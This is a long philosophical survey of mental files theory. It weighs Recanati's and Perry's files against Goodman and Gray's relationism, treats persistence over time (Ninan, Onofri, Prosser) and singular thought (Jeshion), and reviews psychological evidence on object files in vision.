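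Tałasiewicz thinks the test demands too much if it concerns only files that are alike in every respect. Swapping two electrons makes no difference to any explanation in physics, but we don't conclude that an electron is just a relation between a mass and a charge. This is a good defence, but it is not evidence for files, since physicists have independent evidence for electrons, including measurements of their charge. A relationist could also say that the metadata belong to a group of coordinated thoughts, just as a conversation has a beginning and a history without being a separate item that holds the remarks together.

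Pagin's moth case, in which a woman mistakes one moth for two, A and B, is harder for relationists. Tałasiewicz says she has two files, opened on different occasions, while relationists can say only that she has two groups of thoughts. They have difficulty explaining why the thoughts within each group are coordinated.

Under ERF, two of her thoughts about A are coordinated only if there is some channel whose future deliveries she would combine with both. But Pagin stipulates that nothing in her contact with the moth distinguishes A from B. Her only channel therefore also delivers sightings that she assigns to B, and she would not combine those with her thoughts about A. So it seems that no two of her thoughts about A are coordinated, even though she combines them easily.

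In their sequel, Goodman and Gray assume there is a proper way to count these relations, though they admit it will not be easy to find. They would count two relations if someone unknowingly saw one object both directly and in a mirror. But the mirror case involves two paths of light, unlike the moth case. To get two relations in the kitchen, they would have to count partly by how the woman sorts her sightings. They could do this without positing files, but the relations would then depend on the filing they are supposed to justify.

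Tałasiewicz also describes a man who hears a whiz and feels a blow to the head at the same moment. He opens a file for each and suspects that both files concern the same thing. The next time he hears a whiz, he ducks. Tałasiewicz calls this putative linking and says that relationist accounts leave it out. The phenomenon is real, but explaining it doesn't require a special link between files. A belief that the thing he heard is probably the thing that hit him, or just an expectation that a blow will follow a whiz, is enough to explain why he ducks.

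Finally, Tałasiewicz argues that even if relationism explained as much as file theory, philosophers should prefer files, because linguists and psychologists also posit them and treating files as real encourages researchers to ask whether they have found the same thing. He cites Michael Murez, Joulia Smortchkova and Brent Strickland, who used findings about vision to argue against identifying files with the basis of all singular thought. His argument gives philosophers a reason to study the psychology, but not to assume that files exist, since the research may show that different fields have been using one word for different things.

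### Recanati's own case

Recanati does not appear to have published a direct reply to Goodman and Gray. His reasons for calling files mental particulars come from the theory itself. They are the moth case and the claim that a file can still refer to a thing when most of its entries are false.

He also thinks files have a place in psychology. In a passage that Tałasiewicz quotes, he says that a thinker uses a file in thought only if it is sufficiently active, "whatever that amounts to in neural terms". An item that can be more or less active is more than a pattern of inferences. Elsewhere he says that connections with psychology and linguistics give the theory its "empirical bite". But these remarks leave the main evidence to be found, because philosophical examples cannot show that anything in the brain rises and falls in activity as a unit.

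Recanati compares files to containers, but these reasons support only the claim that a file is distinct from its entries, which would also be true of a node in a graph. His arguments therefore support only the particular reading, although his wording suggests the container reading.

The description of Mental Files: New Foundations, an ERC research project he directs, acknowledges a further problem, saying that the framework faces a "foundational crisis". Critics keep objecting that it does not explain what makes something one file, or what makes it the same file later. This objection matters especially to someone who thinks that files are particulars, because we cannot look for individual items without some idea of how to count them. The project aims to rethink the theory's foundations.

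### Does a set of dispositions have a single cause?

Perry's teacher has ten beliefs about the student from Ottumwa and is disposed to combine any two of them, which gives 45 dispositions. Each disposition has a cause, but it doesn't follow that one item causes them all, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is the mother of everyone. Clarke considered only two options, that there are no dispositions or that nothing causes them. The dispositions could instead have many causes, such as 45 separate links.

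The opposite is also possible. A single process might combine any two thoughts that share a symbol, whether they are about the student, Venus or Julius Caesar. This process would contribute to every such disposition in the teacher's mind, and there would be no separate mechanism for thoughts about the student. Clarke needs something between these two extremes, an item for each thing the teacher takes to exist.

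Other sciences have faced similar choices. People with cystic fibrosis often have salty sweat, thick mucus in their lungs and trouble digesting fat. In 1989 geneticists traced these symptoms to faults in one gene, which the body uses to make a channel for chloride in cell membranes. In patients with certain mutations, a drug that helps the channel open improves breathing and lowers the salt in their sweat. Because one change affects both symptoms, this is good evidence that they share a cause.

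The unity of a starling flock is real, but many small connections between birds produce it. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds simulated birds that only avoided collisions, matched their neighbours' speed and direction, and stayed near them. The simulated birds formed flocks without a leader. Field studies later found that each starling responds mainly to a few of its neighbours.

Intelligence test results are an intermediate case. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor common to all the tests. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise if each test drew on a different mixture of many independent abilities. The correlations alone could not settle which explanation was right.

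Clarke's argument leaves files in much the same position as Spearman's general factor. He describes a stable pattern that either a single item or many links could produce, and he has no equivalent of the drug for cystic fibrosis. An injury would support the view that the teacher has a single item for this student if it stopped him combining any of his beliefs about her but left the beliefs themselves and the rest of his reasoning intact. If a general process had failed, he would have trouble combining his beliefs about everyone he knows.

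Clarke might say that the 45 links together are the teacher's file, since he identifies files by what they do and leaves open how a mind realises them. But then to claim that files exist is only to claim that some mechanism produces the dispositions, which relationists never denied. In a note to their sequel, Goodman and Gray complain that Clarke sometimes seems to mean no more than this, and at other times treats files as collections of predicates without saying what effects that structure has.

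### What is left of the dispute

Relationists can accept mental particulars, including representations that stand for things, and Goodman and Gray stress that they do. But they reject the claim that these representations are collections of one-place predicates, such as "is French", that the thinker believes to be true of the thing represented.

Goodman and Gray invent rivals to show how specific the claim that files collect one-place beliefs is. A mind might have files that collect what a person wants to be true of a thing, or files on pairs of things, so that a file on John and Mary records that John is French as "x is French and y is identical to y". They assume that nobody will find these proposals attractive, but they think file theorists have given no reason to favour one-place beliefs either. Psychologists who say that the concept of a bird includes a typical bird can use this structure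 to explain why some people are slower to recognise a chicken as a bird. Goodman and Gray want file theorists to identify comparable effects of files.

This objection counts against Recanati's files, but much less against Clarke's, which can associate a thing with desires and need not contain anything. It isn't clear how much Clarke disagrees with Goodman and Gray. He says that the dots on Strawson's map, as Millikan developed the idea, are files in his sense. Goodman suggests that the very similar points in Pryor's graphs may show how there can be filing without files, because they have no container structure. This suggests that the two sides partly disagree about the word "file".

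There is still a factual question about how minds represent things. The teacher may have one lasting item for his student that all his thoughts about her use, or each thought may have its own representation of her, linked to the others only by relations between them. Tałasiewicz and Recanati need the single lasting item, and so does Clarke if his files are to be more than a name for whatever produces the dispositions.

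## Do files explain how we keep thinking of one thing over time?

A woman sees a crow in her garden crack a walnut by dropping it on the path. The crow has a white feather in its wing. A week later she recognises the crow by its feather, notices that it is limping, and concludes that something that can crack walnuts has a limp. Her belief that the crow can crack walnuts has lasted through a week in which she didn't see the crow and may never have thought of it.

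Perry introduced files to explain this kind of continued belief, by tracing the later belief back to the earlier one through a single file. This gives files a role beyond inference at a single moment. The week's gap seems to require something that was in her mind throughout.

Recanati's version of the theory makes this harder to say, because he ties each file to a relation with the thing, and such relations end. He holds that once he leaves a room, he can no longer think of it as "here" and needs another mode of presentation. Similarly, the woman's file on "that bird" ended when the crow flew away, and a memory file took over. When she recognised the crow, she began to use a third file that draws on both memory and sight, so her one belief has been in three files.

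### A change of mind

Ninan illustrates the difficulty by imagining that he looks at his watch and thinks, "It's 1:00 now." Later he remembers that he forgot to reset the watch after a flight, and thinks that it wasn't 1:00 then. He has changed his mind about one moment. But on Recanati's theory, he first thought of that moment using a "now" file and later using a "then" file, and thoughts in different files don't normally conflict. For example, someone who thinks in the morning that Phosphorus is bright, and in the evening that Hesperus is not, hasn't changed her mind.

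In his book, Recanati answers that the information in the "now" file passes to the "then" file, a process he calls conversion. On this view, Ninan says, a thinker who has an entry in one file would change their mind by converting that file into another and replacing the entry with an incompatible one. Ninan accepts that this would deal with the watch example, but asks why we shouldn't say that the "now" and "then" files are the same.

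One reason is that people act differently on the two thoughts. Someone who thinks that a meeting starts now will hurry to it, while someone who thinks of the same moment as past will not. Ninan agrees that "now" and "then" are, in a good sense, two ways of thinking of a time, but he denies that this is the sense Frege was after. Frege wanted modes of presentation to capture the rational relations between beliefs, and a belief can conflict with one the thinker held yesterday as well as with one she holds at the same time. Frege himself wrote that a person can express today's thought tomorrow by replacing "today" with "yesterday". Ninan thinks this example is mistaken, since someone can remember a warm day without realising that it was yesterday, but he accepts the general point.

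### Onofri's dilemma

Onofri (2015) argues in *Mental Files and Rational Inferences* that conversion doesn't rescue the theory. Recanati needs files both to keep thoughts apart in Frege cases and to join them when a thinker trades on identity. The woman could have wondered whether the crow in front of her was the one she remembered, which suggests that the remembered crow and the seen crow have different files. But she combined what she remembered with what she saw without wondering, which suggests a single file.

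If the file is strictly the same, it is too broad to distinguish the two ways she might have thought of the crow, so it cannot be a mode of presentation. If there are instead two files, which count as the same only because she converted one into the other, then the conversion explains why her inference is rational, and sameness of file has no part in the explanation.

In *Cognitive Dynamics*, Recanati (2015) replies that Onofri has put the wrong file in the premises. For the purposes of logic, he says, an inference happens at one time, even if its premises concern different times. Applied to the crow, his analysis is as follows:

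1. During the week, the woman believes that the crow cracked a walnut, and she holds this belief in a memory file.
2. On recognising the crow, she converts the memory file into a more inclusive one that rests on memory and sight, and her belief about the walnut goes into it.
3. She adds to the inclusive file that the crow is limping.
4. Both predicates are now in one file, so she may conclude that something that cracked a walnut has a limp.

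The memory file no longer exists when she draws the conclusion. If she had doubted that it was the same crow, she would have had two files then and would have needed a further premise. Recanati therefore posits narrow files for a thinker who keeps her sources apart and inclusive files for one who joins them. He treats the watch case the same way. Ninan's later thought contradicts an updated version of the earlier one, "It was 1:00 then", which is in the same file.

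This is a good answer to Onofri's dilemma about inference, but it gives up Perry's explanation of continued belief. The woman can combine two beliefs on the second Sunday because they are in the same file. That can't explain why one of them is the belief she formed on the first Sunday, because that belief was in a different file. Conversion explains this, and Onofri's complaint still applies here because calling the files "the same" adds nothing.

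Conversion can also go wrong. Suppose the limping bird is a different crow that also has a white feather. The woman again has one inclusive file and draws the same conclusion, but the entry about the walnut comes from one crow and the entry about the limp from the other. When she draws the inference, nothing in her files distinguishes this case from the original one. What matters is how she connected the new sighting with the old information. Recanati could say that being entitled to combine two premises doesn't guarantee that the premises are good, just as a valid proof can start from a false axiom. That seems right, but then files explain only the entitlement to combine.

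### One file from the start

A theorist who wants files to do what Perry asked can let them last longer. Ninan suggests basing a file on a relation that survives changes in the thinker's situation. In the watch case, a person would stand in this relation to a moment if it is the present moment and she is conscious, or if she has a suitable memory of it. Ninan admits that one could object to joining two conditions with "or", but he thinks the combined relation corresponds to a real psychological process.

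For the crow, the list would have to include seeing it, remembering it, being able to recognise it, and perhaps hearing about it from a neighbour. The relation then comes close to the one behind Recanati's encyclopedia entries. Recanati already accepts these lasting files, so Ninan asks why he also needs the short-lived ones.

Papineau (2013), in *Comments on François Recanati's Mental Files*, argues that there is no need for them. On his view, a person opens a potentially permanent file on something when she first sees it, and the same file becomes active whenever she remembers the thing or meets it again. So the woman has had one file on the crow all along. She does represent it in a special way, as "that thing there", when she looks at it or reaches for it, but Papineau assigns this to automatic systems that guide action and do not store information. He treats the word "you" similarly.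 Someone who tells John that he gave a good talk uses his ordinary file on John, and an unconscious speech-production system picks "you" because John is the person he is addressing.

Recanati answered Papineau with a case of doubt. Someone meets a man who looks like John, is puzzled by his moustache, and wonders, "Is that man John?" Papineau can say that the thinker has two files and will discard the new one if the man turns out to be John. Recanati thinks this leaves out a difference in kind between the files, because "that man" depends on what the thinker sees now, while "John" depends on information from many sources. He also sees no reason why a short-lived file could not store information while it lasts.

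Still, Recanati conceded that something stays constant as the files change. In the same reply, he suggested that a file's referential index could pass to its successors and do everything Papineau's lasting file was meant to do. By 2015 he was willing to call a sequence of files linked by conversion a "dynamic file", and to accept Papineau's picture as long as it kept the short-lived files and the operations on them.

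Prosser (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Mental Files*, sides with Papineau. He points out that two physical objects must differ at any given time, for example in location, but neither has to keep the feature that distinguishes them. A file could likewise draw on sight today and memory tomorrow. Someone who doubts whether that man is John has two files with different sources, but it doesn't follow that either file would end if its source changed.

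Prosser also has a reply to the argument from action. Suppose someone thinks "It's always raining here" and opens her umbrella. She walks away, keeping track of the place, and thinks "It's always raining there", which gives her no reason to open it. Prosser says she has one file on the place, in which the entry "is thereabouts" has replaced "is hereabouts". She acts differently because she believes something different about the place. In the watch example, the file on the moment loses the entry "is present". The mind must still connect these entries with action in a way that it doesn't connect others. The special role of "here" and "now" has therefore moved from the file to an entry in it, which is enough to let the file last.

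### Merging, splitting and stages

Files that last over time raise a problem because they can merge and split. Suppose someone has one file for Hesperus, H, and another for Phosphorus, P. She learns that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet and merges the files into V. She can carry over her beliefs about Hesperus without a further premise, so by Prosser's criterion V is the same file as H. The same is true of her beliefs about Phosphorus, so V is also the same file as P. Since identity is transitive, H and P should be the same file, but they were separate before the merge.

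It is less obvious that one person's file can split in the relevant way. Prosser imagines someone who mistakenly decides that London is two cities, one the capital and the other the most populous city in the country. She would have to sort her beliefs about London between the two new files, and neither would inherit them all. He therefore imagines a whole person dividing into two people, each with a copy of every file.

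Recanati gives an example that does not involve a person splitting in two. A man sees an object and opens a file on it. The object disintegrates, but a drug makes him hallucinate that it is still there. Later he wonders whether the object he remembers is the one he now seems to see. To wonder this, he needs two files, one based on memory and one on apparent perception. Both continue the original file equally. If continuing a file meant being identical to it, the two later files would be the same file, and he could not have this doubt.

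Philosophers face the same problem with people. If a person could divide into two, each with her memories, she could not be identical to both. One response is that people extend through time as well as space, so there were two people all along, who shared their early years as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. Prosser finds this response unattractive for files, because it implies that a thinker has two modes of presentation before the split, when she could not yet rationally have two attitudes.

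He prefers the stage theory, on which a person is strictly a momentary stage. To say that she was once a child is to say that an earlier stage, suitably related to this one, was a child. Similarly, a lasting file is a series of brief file-stages. Two stages belong to one file if the thinker can trade on identity between them, that is, carry a belief from one to the other without an extra premise. One stage can be related in this way to two later ones without contradiction, because all three stages are distinct. "Same file", like "same person", is shorthand for a relation between stages.

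The stage theory solves the logical problem, and it doesn't by itself make files any less real than tables, which could have stages too. How the stages are connected matters more. Physical processes connect the stages of a table, and we can describe those processes without mentioning anyone's reasoning, but Prosser connects the stages of a file by the thinker's ability to trade on identity. If that ability makes them stages of one file, the existence of one file can't explain the ability. Prosser accepts this. He calls the file a metaphor for how a thinker organises information, and thinks that the organisation needs a separate explanation in terms of her continuing contact with the thing. He thinks relationism differs from his own view only in terminology.

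Recanati also takes stages to be basic, but he doubts that any relation between them can replace identity. He asks whether uses of a file at different times are ever strongly coordinated, meaning that if either refers, both must refer to the same thing. In the hallucination case they are not, because the file first referred to the object and later, with its entries intact, referred to nothing. He suspects that only uses at a single moment qualify, though he says the issue is far from settled. If he is right, no relation could make two stages strictly one mode of presentation, and the theory explains how thoughts combine at a moment much better than how we keep thinking of one thing over time.

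### Filing that continues without files

Goodman and Gray had already argued that inference at a moment doesn't require files, and in their 2024 sequel they reach a similar conclusion about thought over time. Perry claims that the right causal process must connect a belief to its predecessor, and also that this process operates on a lasting file. Goodman and Gray accept the first claim but find no argument for the second in Perry's examples. They note that Perry himself says his notion of believing the same thing ultimately depends on the identity of a causal path.

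Goodman and Gray next ask whether rationality requires files that last. Suppose that it is irrational to change one's mind for no reason. We might say that if you believe something is F, and learn nothing relevant, you shouldn't later believe that it is not F. But someone who doesn't know that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans's pen name may steadily believe that Eliot was an author and that Evans was not. Her belief about Eliot on Monday and her belief about Evans on Tuesday would break the rule, although she hasn't changed her mind. Goodman and Gray therefore add the condition that the later belief is coordinated with the earlier one. The revised rule requires coordination across time, but still makes no reference to files. It also extends easily to desires, whereas a file that contains only a person's beliefs does not explain how she can go on wanting to see Hesperus for years.

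Goodman and Gray explain how beliefs at different times are coordinated by appealing to what they call an object-directed update process. Such a process takes a body of coordinated thoughts and produces a later body, so that it is no accident if the information behind both comes from one thing. Following a bird by eye is an example, even if the bird seems to change shape and colour so much that no earlier description still fits. Learning the bird's name while watching it is another, since a thinker who adds this new source has to be sensitive to whether it concerns the same bird. The process may also add a conclusion, such as that a bird with this bill and tail is a yellow-billed cuckoo, or may keep the old beliefs unchanged.

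The woman's memory and her recognition of the crow make up such a process if white feathers are rare among the local crows. If half the crows had a white feather, she would be right only by luck, and on this account her new beliefs would not continue the old ones.

Goodman and Gray hold that a later body of thoughts is coordinated with an earlier one only if "a sufficient proportion" of the later thoughts arose in the right way. Not every later thought has to come from the process, so a mental glitch might add a stray belief without breaking the connection. They accept that this condition is vague and leave a more exact measure to future work.

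Counting beliefs is a more serious problem than the vagueness. Suppose that the woman keeps her belief about the walnut all week but also gains nine beliefs about the crow through confusion with her dreams. Only one of her ten beliefs now has the right history. If one in ten is too few, she no longer continues to believe that the crow cracked a walnut, although nothing has happened to that belief. We could look at the history of each belief separately, but then a glitch that led her to deny that the crow cracked a walnut would not count as a change of mind, as it surely should. A file theorist can say that the file is the same in both cases, but must then explain what makes it the same. Goodman and Gray think it is better to address that question directly.

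Prosser gives a reason to think that memory nonetheless needs something that lasts. Suppose a person who takes Hesperus and Phosphorus for two planets believes on Monday that Hesperus is bright and Phosphorus is pretty. On Tuesday she still believes this, and not that Hesperus is pretty and Phosphorus is bright. If her thoughts on the two days had nothing in common but the planet they are about, it would be puzzling that she still links each predicate to the right name.

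Something must therefore carry the arrangement from one day to the next, but it need not be a single representation. Goodman and Gray draw a comparison with the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, who held in 1966 that remembering an event requires a causal connection to it through traces in the mind. Even they allowed the trace to be a succession of states. Similarly, the electrical charges that store a document in an ordinary computer's main memory leak away, and the machine restores them many times a second, so the document outlasts any particular charge.

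The comparison also helps the file theorist, because the machine restores each charge at the same address, and the addresses last. Whatever preserves the woman's information about the crow must keep it separate from her information about other birds and add new sightings to the right group. It might use a lasting address, a symbol that recurs in each belief, or the contents of the beliefs, such as the white feather. Contents will not always be enough. The woman who takes one moth for two may believe exactly the same things about each. Yet if she keeps track of both overnight, each group of thoughts in the morning continues one group from the evening before, so at least two separate causal chains must run through the night.

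Perry wrote that such a path in the mind "plays the role of an object in the world". Goodman and Gray take this as a sign that his files were a metaphor. But a chain that we can count, that lasts, and that affects what a person later infers has much of what the particular reading requires. Their argument removes the need for containers, and they say that a theory of how minds implement coordination may need object representations for coordination to connect. We can't tell from continued belief whether each chain passes through one lasting item or a series of replacements, since the woman would recognise her crow and remember the walnut either way.

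## Do files pick out one kind of thing in human psychology?

The case of the crow doesn't settle whether a lasting item lies behind a person's thoughts about one thing, and many file theorists have looked to psychology for evidence. The evidence they can hope to find depends on how much they want files to explain. Jeshion and Recanati make the strongest claim, that all and only singular thoughts use files. If so, seeing a stranger, remembering a friend and wondering about a dead author all depend on one psychological mechanism, and we could learn about the rest from experiments on one of them. Goodman published two papers against this claim in 2016, one about Jeshion's version and one about the claim in general.

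### Caring about a thing

Goodman's *Cognitivism, Significance and Singular Thought* places Jeshion's view, cognitivism, between two others. On the acquaintance theory, a person can have singular thoughts only about things she has perceived, or has heard of through a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who perceived them. On semantic instrumentalism, she needs only a word that refers directly to the thing, and she can introduce that word herself. For example, the philosopher Gareth Evans introduced the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. An instrumentalist would say that anyone who understands this name can have singular thoughts about the inventor.

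Jeshion finds the acquaintance theory too strict and instrumentalism too lax. A runner sees footprints on a beach, thinks that whoever left them has big feet, and forgets about it. Jeshion expects us to deny that this thought is singular. But a parent who finds a grown bear's prints near the family's campsite, and says the family should get off the bear's turf, seems to be thinking about that particular bear. Likewise, an adopted man who longs to meet his biological mother seems to be thinking about her in particular. The bear and the mother matter to the thinkers' plans and feelings, while the stranger with big feet does not. Jeshion calls this significance, and claims that the mind automatically opens a file on a thing if and only if it is significant to the thinker. She also holds that a thought is singular because it uses a file, so on her view significance determines which thoughts are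 singular.

Goodman finds it plausible that people keep files on the things they care about, at least when they aren't looking at them, but she doubts that this makes their thoughts singular. Believing that it will rain and doubting that it will rain are different states of mind with the same content, so the mind can handle two thoughts differently even when they represent the same thing. She also objects that Jeshion relies on the link between files and singular thought without arguing for it independently.

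Goodman's counterexample is a collector who wants the earliest surviving Chinese teacup of a certain style, in a certain shade of blue, with a certain pattern and weight. She searches antique shops every weekend, forms and revises beliefs about the cup, and comes home disappointed. By Jeshion's rule, she should have a file on the cup. But she cares about the cup only as whichever one fits the description. If she thinks a cup in Italy fits, she will plan to buy it, and if she then finds it is the wrong colour, she will lose interest. Her thought is therefore descriptive, about whatever cup has the right properties.

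Jeshion's adopted man is hard to distinguish from the collector. If he traced a woman and then learned that she had not given birth to him, he too would go on looking for someone else. Jeshion could say that he has longed for one particular woman all along, but the collector could say the same about the cup she wants. Intuitions about singularity seem too uncertain here to establish a rule about how minds work.

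### A file on whoever invented the zip

In *Against the Mental-files Conception of Singular Thought*, Goodman argues that a file can be descriptive. She gives the example of a file that is governed by a description but still does the usual jobs of a file.

Her example is George de Mestral, the Swiss engineer who invented Velcro. She imagines him, before Velcro succeeded, brooding about whoever invented the zip. He decides that this man lives in the largest mansion in town and spends his winters in the south of France. When a manufacturer turns Velcro down, he concludes that the inventor of the zip must have bribed the company. De Mestral updates these beliefs and combines them freely, as he would beliefs about a neighbour.

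Yet the description "the inventor of the zip" controls the file. The file is about whoever invented the zip, so de Mestral may be wrong that the man owns a mansion but can't be wrong that he invented the zip. The description also determines what de Mestral may add. He is entitled to add "paid off the manufacturer" only if he has reason to think that the inventor of the zip did so. Goodman also claims that the file lasts only as long as the description stays in it.

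She expects this last claim to be the most controversial. Suppose de Mestral meets a man he takes to be the inventor, comes to know him well, and later learns that the man had only bought the patent. De Mestral would probably cross out "invented the zip" and keep the rest of the file. A file theorist can say that the meeting gave the file a new basis, so the description no longer governed it. But a theorist who says this accepts that the file was descriptive before they met. The detective who kept notes on the Elm Street burglar was in the same position as de Mestral before the meeting.

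If Goodman is right, people use files in some thoughts that are not singular. Moldovan (2015), in *Singular Thought*, also questions whether singular thought is a single phenomenon. He distinguishes a thought's being fit to refer to a particular thing from its actually referring to one. Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan seem to have been fit to refer but to have referred to nothing. Moldovan holds that files, or concepts like them, help to explain fitness, while contact with the thing helps to explain success. On this view, files explain only part of what philosophers call singular thought.

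These arguments don't count against the existence of files, and Goodman says hers don't. They also don't support the view that files are lasting items, since de Mestral's case fits the pattern reading as well as the particular reading.

### Object files in vision

Murez, Smortchkova and Strickland (2020), in *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought*, agree that reflection alone cannot establish a link between files and singular thought, but point out that the link might still be an empirical fact about humans. Files would then have to be a psychological natural kind, a category whose members share discoverable properties that reveal how the underlying mechanism works.

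They illustrate such properties with two ways of multiplying. A machine that computes 3 × 6 by adding 3 repeatedly takes twice as long as it does for 3 × 3, while a machine that works digit by digit does not. Both give the right answers, but the timing shows which method each uses. This kind of evidence could get beyond the pattern reading, since it concerns more than which conclusions a thinker draws.

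Most of the evidence concerns object files, which psychologists describe as temporary visual representations that stay with an object as it moves and record what it looks like. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs published the classic experiments in 1992. In one version, a person sees two boxes, one containing the letter B and the other the letter S. The letters vanish and the boxes move, one to the left and one to the right. A letter then appears in one of the boxes, and the person names it as fast as she can. She is faster if that letter was in the same box before. Each final position is equally far from both starting positions, so location cannot explain the advantage. Information about the letter seems to have travelled with the box.

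In another task, a person sees eight to twelve identical circles on a screen. Some flash to mark them as targets, and then all the circles move unpredictably for around ten seconds. People can usually pick out the targets afterwards if there are no more than about four, but they do much worse with more. Since the circles look alike, people must follow them by their paths. Cohesion matters too, because people cannot track things that pour from place to place like sand.

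Visual memory shows a similar limit. In experiments by Steven Luck and Edward Vogel, people saw an array of shapes and then had to detect any change in a second array. They could remember about four colours on four squares. They did almost as well with sixteen features if these belonged to only four objects. This suggests that the limit depends on the number of objects as well as the number of features. Murez and colleagues note that someone who thinks the mind uses repeated symbols would have to add that repeating one symbol four times takes less memory than using four different symbols once each.

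These results are the best evidence for the particular reading, but they cover only vision. They suggest that each object has its own representation, which carries information about it and takes up room in a limited system. They support the container reading less clearly, because a point in a graph with four lines attached could explain the memory results just as well as a card with four entries.

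Psychologists disagree about the limit of four. People can track fewer circles when the circles move faster or come closer together, and they remember fewer objects when the objects are more complex. Some researchers conclude that the mind spreads a flexible resource over the scene and has no fixed set of files. Murez and colleagues reply that the file theory requires only part of the limit to depend on the number of objects. If people can hold two complex objects but not three, they should remember three features on each of two objects better than two features on each of three. Both cases involve six features, so a difference would be due to the number of objects.

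Object files also fit awkwardly with the philosophers' idea that a thinker can tell whether she is thinking of something in the same way. Stephen Mitroff and colleagues showed people two discs that approached each other and then separated, so that they could appear either to pass through each other or to bounce. Even when people consciously saw the discs pass through, their responses showed the advantage expected if the discs had bounced. This is good evidence that the visual system matches objects by a mechanism distinct from the person's own judgements, which supports the particular reading. But it also suggests that an object file is not always the person's mode of presentation, which was the main role philosophers had given files.

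### Pictures or lists?

Researchers who accept object files disagree about what is in them. E. J. Green and Jake Quilty-Dunn argue that an object file is more like a list than a picture, with separate symbols for separate features. They cite variations on the task with letters in boxes. If the word "apple" appears in a box and vanishes, people name a picture of an apple faster when it appears in that box than in another box. The advantage also carries over from "bread" to "BREAD", which looks different, and from a picture of a telephone to the sound of ringing. A record with a symbol for apples or telephones would explain these results, but a stored picture of what first appeared would not.

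Block (2023), in *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File*, replies that these experiments do not test perception. People see only empty boxes for a second or more between the word and the picture, and in one experiment the advantage survived a gap of eight seconds. The most picture-like kind of visual memory lasts a few hundred milliseconds, and a fragile short-term kind lasts no more than about five seconds. Block therefore attributes the advantage to working memory, which keeps information available for reasoning.

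Ned Block argues that object representations in perception are picture-like. If two bars at different angles flash alternately, people can see one bar rotating through the angles in between. When the experimenters change the depth cues so that the bars no longer look like separate objects, people see movement but no rotation. Working memory is different. In a brain-imaging study by Yuna Kwak and Clay Curtis, people remembered either the orientation of a striped pattern or the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving. The researchers reconstructed a similar oriented stripe in both cases from brain activity while people were remembering, although the dots contained no stripe. Block concludes that "object file" names two fundamentally different kinds of thing, and that psychologists should drop the term.

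Green disputes this division. *The Perception–Cognition Border*, his paper in the same volume, argues that some elements of thought are picture-like and some elements of perception are not. A conference abstract, *Probing the language of perception*, reports a result that fits Green and Quilty-Dunn's view. When people saw one red tilted bar among green tilted bars, they preferred the description "That red bar is tilted" to "That tilted bar is red". The preferred description uses the feature that made the bar stand out to pick it out, and puts the other feature in the predicate. The abstract suggests that vision has a language-like structure of its own, but people may just have been choosing the more helpful English sentence. *Visual Reference and Iconic Content* (2022) defends the opposite view, that object files are icons.

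A list-like object file would be the closest thing in psychology to Strawson's card. If it had separate places for colour and shape, one could ask whether information in one place disappears when information in another does. An image-like file would support the particular reading but give little support to the idea of separate entries. The dispute over format therefore matters most to the container reading, and current evidence does not settle it. Block's argument is a bigger problem for the claim that all files are of one kind. If seeing an apple and remembering it a second later depend on different kinds of representation, it is harder to believe that thoughts about Cicero depend on the same kind as either.

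### Things that are not objects

On the usual account, object files apply to solid things that hold together and move along continuous paths. But people have singular thoughts about shadows, the sky, particular hours, companies, the number seven and themselves. Murez and colleagues call this the problem of referential range. If mental files are like object files, they seem unsuited to most of what we think about, and if they are not, we can learn little about them from experiments on object files.

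There are two ways to reduce this gap. Green (2018), in *What do object files pick out?*, argues that the evidence allows object files to apply more widely, to whatever the visual system groups together by its ordinary principles of organisation. Murez and colleagues suggest that there are other kinds of perceptual file, and they make a case for event files. In an experiment by Justin Wood, people watched up to five short movements, such as raising an arm, and then judged whether any of them had changed. They could remember two or three. They did as well with three events that had nine properties in total as with three events that had three, but worse with four events that had four. This resembles Luck and Vogel's result, and it supports the particular reading for events in the same limited way, but not for shadows or the number seven.

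### From seeing to thinking

The other difficulty concerns the move from perception to thought. Someone who sees a yellow ball go behind a screen and a red cup come out the other side at the right moment will experience one thing changing, even if she is sure that there are two. Her beliefs do not correct her object files. Murez and Recanati point out that the files philosophers describe take part in reasoning, where norms of rationality apply, and they regard object files as precursors of those files. In Zenon Pylyshyn's view, the visual mechanism that picks out an object can't misrepresent the object, because it doesn't represent it as anything. By contrast, the man who sees burning trousers in the mirror misrepresents himself as somebody else.

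The psychologists Susan Carey and Fei Xu think that people reason about individuals using a system separate from object files. In one experiment, ten-month-old infants saw a red ball come out from one side of a screen and a blue ball from the other, and seemed to expect only one object behind it. Adults would infer that there were two, because they know that balls do not change colour. Carey and Xu think the adult's judgement comes from a later system, which relies on beliefs about kinds and properties and takes over from object files when people think. If they are right, files are real but belong mainly to vision.

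Murez and colleagues look for evidence that files extend into thought, and the findings are mixed. Recanati had speculated that a listener can follow only about four people through a string of pronouns, just as a viewer can follow about four circles. If a single store served both, remembering words should interfere with tracking circles. But people can easily track four circles while remembering four spoken items. Language and vision could have separate stores with the same limit, but researchers would then still need to show that the limit in language applies to files rather than to some other grouping of information.

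Memory for facts offers a better prospect. The more facts people have recently learned about something, the longer they take to retrieve any one of them, which psychologists call the fan effect. Gabriel Radvansky found that the size of this effect depends on how the facts fit together. People find it harder to remember that the palm is in the hotel, the library and the school than that the hotel has a palm, a phone and a plate. Only the facts about the hotel can form a single scene. But when each place can hold only one person, people find it easier to remember one person in several places than several people in one place.

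Murez and colleagues see this as a hint of something like files for people and places. It shows that people group facts and that the grouping affects how fast they answer. But it does not show that they keep one file for each thing, since facts about the palm seem to be grouped sometimes by the palm and sometimes by the building. Recanati's theory also requires facts to be grouped by the source from which the person learned them, and these facts are not.

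Their own experiments tested for files more directly. People had to remember up to three facts about each of several individuals and then detect changes. If each individual had a file that worked like an object file, six facts about two people should be easier to remember than six facts about six people. They found no such advantage, and performance depended only on the total number of facts. They describe this work as ongoing, and files on people one has just read about may differ from files on old friends. Still, this is the closest parallel to the main experiment in vision, and it doesn't support the idea that people have lasting files that count as units in memory.

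Two further results cast doubt on extending the properties of object files to thought, or the reverse. First, people do not always rely on continuous movement to judge whether something is the same individual. Buddhist tradition holds that the Dalai Lama returns in a new body, and a boy who might be the next one has to choose between his predecessor's possessions and identical copies. Second, Jeshion's rule about significance does not seem to apply to infants' object files. Peter Krøjgaard repeated the experiment with the screen using each child's favourite toy and an unfamiliar object, and the child's attachment made no difference.

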